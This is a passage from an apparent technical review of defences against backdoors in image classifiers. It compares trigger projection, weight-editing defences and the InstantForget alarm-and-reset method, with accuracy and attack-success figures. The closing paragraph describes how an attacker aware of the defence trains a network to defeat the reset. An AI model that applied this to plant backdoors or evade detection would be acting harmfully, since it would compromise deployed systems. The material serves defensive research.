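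But the bound doesn't require the features of clean pictures to move. A mask placed exactly on the sticker and filled in well would move the features of the stickered sign a long way and leave every clean sign untouched. Fu and colleagues came close to this when they gave TrustVLA an oracle mask, and the robots performed nearly as well as they did without a trigger.

The conflict comes from not knowing what the trigger is. Write the average movement of the scores separately for clean and triggered pictures:

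C = E‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖ over clean pictures
B = E‖f(x′) − f(T(x′))‖ over triggered pictures

The defender wants a large B and a small C. C can be zero if they know the trigger. Otherwise, they have to apply something like a blur to every picture, and a stronger blur generally increases both B and C. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with ShrinkPad, more padding lowered both ASR and clean accuracy.

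The shuffle helps because the U-Net can no longer succeed by leaving the picture unchanged. Chen and colleagues also argue that moving the features further raises the limit on how much predictions can change. But a higher limit doesn't make predictions change, let alone make them correct, so it doesn't resolve the conflict either.

### Working out what a defence costs

A drop in clean accuracy is also a less direct measure of this trade-off than it looks. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran several weight-editing defences on poisoned networks and on almost identical twins, trained in the same way with at most ten poisoned pictures and no working backdoor. This lets them split the reported cost in two:

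reported cost = accuracy lost by the twin + extra loss on the poisoned network

For a patch backdoor, fine-tuning lowered the poisoned networks' accuracy by 2.10 points and the twins' by only 0.13. I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy by 5.70 points, more than the entire drop reported for the poisoned networks. The effect of a defence also depends on how the network was first trained. A popular benchmark trains its warp-backdoored networks without ever lowering the learning rate, which leaves them less accurate than they could be. With that training, three defences based on fine-tuning raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, but with a normal learning-rate schedule they lowered it by 0.78.

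REFINE's gains may have a similar origin. On a vision transformer with the label-consistent backdoor, REFINE raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.39% to 80.36%. Chen and colleagues attribute their smaller gains on ImageNet to the extra layers that the U-Net adds. If that is right, a weak network would improve whether or not anyone had poisoned it, and the defender could not infer from the gain how much stopping a backdoor lowers clean accuracy.

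### Projecting out the trigger

Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, begins with a test of the most obvious way to edit a network's features. If a trigger always pushes the features in roughly the same direction u, the defender can remove whatever part of a picture's features h lies along it:

h ← h − (h · u)u

With features (3, 4) and a trigger direction of (0, 1), for example, this projection leaves (3, 0).

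Yu gave the method a large advantage by supplying 5,000 pairs of clean and triggered pictures for each test. He compared their features to find the main directions of change, then tried 54 combinations of how many directions to remove and how strongly. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, removing a single direction completely was best for all four triggers, but it worked well only for the patch:

| Trigger | Concentration in an early layer | Average gap | Predictions moved off the target | ASR at the best setting |
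|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.939 | −0.667 | 85.8% | 13.9% |
| Warp | 0.007 | 0.108 | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Blend | 0.000 | 0.444 | 11.8% | 88.8% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 0.000 | 0.754 | 6.0% | 94.1% |

The second column measures how concentrated the trigger's effect is in a few places at an early layer. It separates the patch from the other three triggers, but it doesn't explain why projection changed 32.5% of predictions for warps and only 6.0% for stripes, when both affect the whole picture. Knowing whether a trigger is local is therefore not enough to predict how hard it will be to remove. Location may still matter, but the test included only one local trigger, so it can't rule this out.

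Projection failed even though it found the right direction. For all four triggers, that direction was almost parallel to the one the final layer uses to recognise the target class, with an alignment between 0.93 and 0.97. LEACE, a more precise method of erasing a concept from a network's features, still left an average ASR of 99.2%.

Yu's explanation is the gap in the third column:

gap = m − (δₜ + δₒ)

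The margin m is the target class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, before projection. Projection lowers the target's score by δₜ and raises the highest other score by δₒ. Suppose a stop sign with a sticker on it scores 9 for "speed limit" and 3 for "stop", so m = 6. If projection lowers the "speed limit" score by 4 and raises the "stop" score by 1, the gap is 6 − 5 = 1, and the model still predicts "speed limit". If projection lowers the first score by 5 and raises the second by 2, the gap is 6 − 7 = −1, and the model predicts "stop".

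Over twelve combinations of trigger and training run, the average gap had a correlation of −0.982 with the share of predictions that moved off the target. A strong correlation is almost guaranteed, because the gap is the target's remaining lead after projection, and a prediction changes exactly when that lead becomes negative. To calculate the gap, a defender needs triggered pictures and has to apply the projection, and could then count the changed predictions directly. The useful finding is that an edit can remove the right direction and still leave the target class ahead.

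Projection also reduced accuracy on clean pictures of the target class from 96.9% to an average of 76.5%, but overall clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 2.3 points. With ten equally common classes, a loss of 20.4 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.04 points.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, show that this can also happen outside the target class. In one repair on CIFAR-100, ASR fell to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points, which gains in other classes hid. The damaged classes varied across their tests.

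### An alarm and a neutral feature

InstantForget separates the decision to intervene from the correction. It first measures how unusual a picture's features are, using the Mahalanobis distance from the average clean picture:

s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The mean μ and covariance Σ come from 2,000 clean pictures. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a picture is 2 above average on both. The first contributes (2/2)² = 1 to the score and the second (2/0.5)² = 16, because a difference of 2 is ordinary for the first feature and very unusual for the second.

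The defender sets the alarm threshold so that about 10% of clean pictures exceed it. If a picture's score is above the threshold, InstantForget replaces its features with

(1 − β)h + βMₙ

where Mₙ is the average of the features of clean pictures outside the target class. The choice of this neutral point is critical. Using zeros or the target class's average instead left an ASR of 99.8%, and using the average of all clean pictures left 83.1%. The defender must therefore know the target class, and InstantForget has no step for finding it.

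On the four CIFAR-10 backdoors, InstantForget cut average ASR from 99.5% to 7.1%. Nearly all of the remainder came from the warping backdoor, which still had an ASR of 27.7%, while the other three were below 1%. Average clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%.

Yu also ran four methods that change the weights, and the best of them left an average ASR of 33.0%. The comparison may understate how well these methods work. I-BAU, for instance, left an ASR of 82.4% for warps in Yu's tests but less than 3% in three other teams' tests on CIFAR-10. Yu omitted eight more methods, including Neural Cleanse and SAU, because they didn't produce complete results.

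### The same answer for every alarm

In the main tests, β was 1, so the formula replaced each flagged picture's own features entirely with Mₙ. Because all flagged pictures then had the same features, the final layer had to give them the same label. If that label were "frog", every flagged aeroplane, truck and dog would be labelled "frog".

One of Yu's tests confirms this. When he reset every picture instead of only the flagged ones, clean accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as for a defence that replaces every picture with a grey square. Yu doesn't report recovered accuracy, but it would also be around 10%, since the alarm caught 92.6% of triggered pictures. He chose β and the threshold using a score that penalised high ASR and low clean accuracy but didn't reward classifying triggered pictures correctly. That selection used triggered pictures, although fitting the defence to a new network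 afterwards requires only clean ones.

InstantForget is better understood as a detector with a fixed fallback answer, and it detected triggers well. Given one triggered picture and one clean one, it scored the triggered picture as more suspicious 98.1% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the detector SCALE-UP and 53.4% for STRIP. With its threshold set to flag 10% of clean pictures, STRIP caught only 21.4% of triggered ones. But a defender who trusts the detector would usually do better to refuse a flagged picture than to give it the fixed label "frog".

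*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) edits features without discarding the picture. It reverses the shift that a trigger causes in the network's internal activations, so that triggered pictures return to their original classes without any change to the weights. It depends on trigger inversion, because a detector must first estimate the target class and the trigger. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) also uses directions in a network's internal features to counter backdoors at run time, and it rules out defences that need training.

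### Where the alarm or the reset fails

With the same settings, InstantForget worked on six of eight types of network. On ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, ASR was below 3% even for warps. On VGG-16, average ASR was 89.1% because the alarm flagged only 10.1% of triggered pictures, about the same share as for clean ones. On EfficientNet-B0, it flagged 27.2%, and ASR was 72.0%. A defender with only clean pictures would see the expected 10% false-alarm rate on both networks and have no sign that the defense was failing.

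The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the target class. After the defence, accuracy on clean pictures of the target class was 93.7% when the target was cars and 72.6% when it was cats. On brain scans and chest X-rays, InstantForget cut ASR to zero for patch and blend triggers, but clean accuracy on the target class was between 74.3% and 80.0%. False alarms are especially worrying here because the reset gives every flagged scan the same diagnosis.

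Attackers who know about the defence can defeat it. Yu trained backdoored networks with an added penalty that kept triggered features close to the centre of the clean ones. The alarm still caught 96.9% of triggered pictures, but ASR after the reset was 99.6%. Since flagged pictures all receive the same features, Mₙ, the network must have been assigning Mₙ itself to the target class. A defender who knows the target class can check for this in advance by passing Mₙ through the final layer and reading the label.
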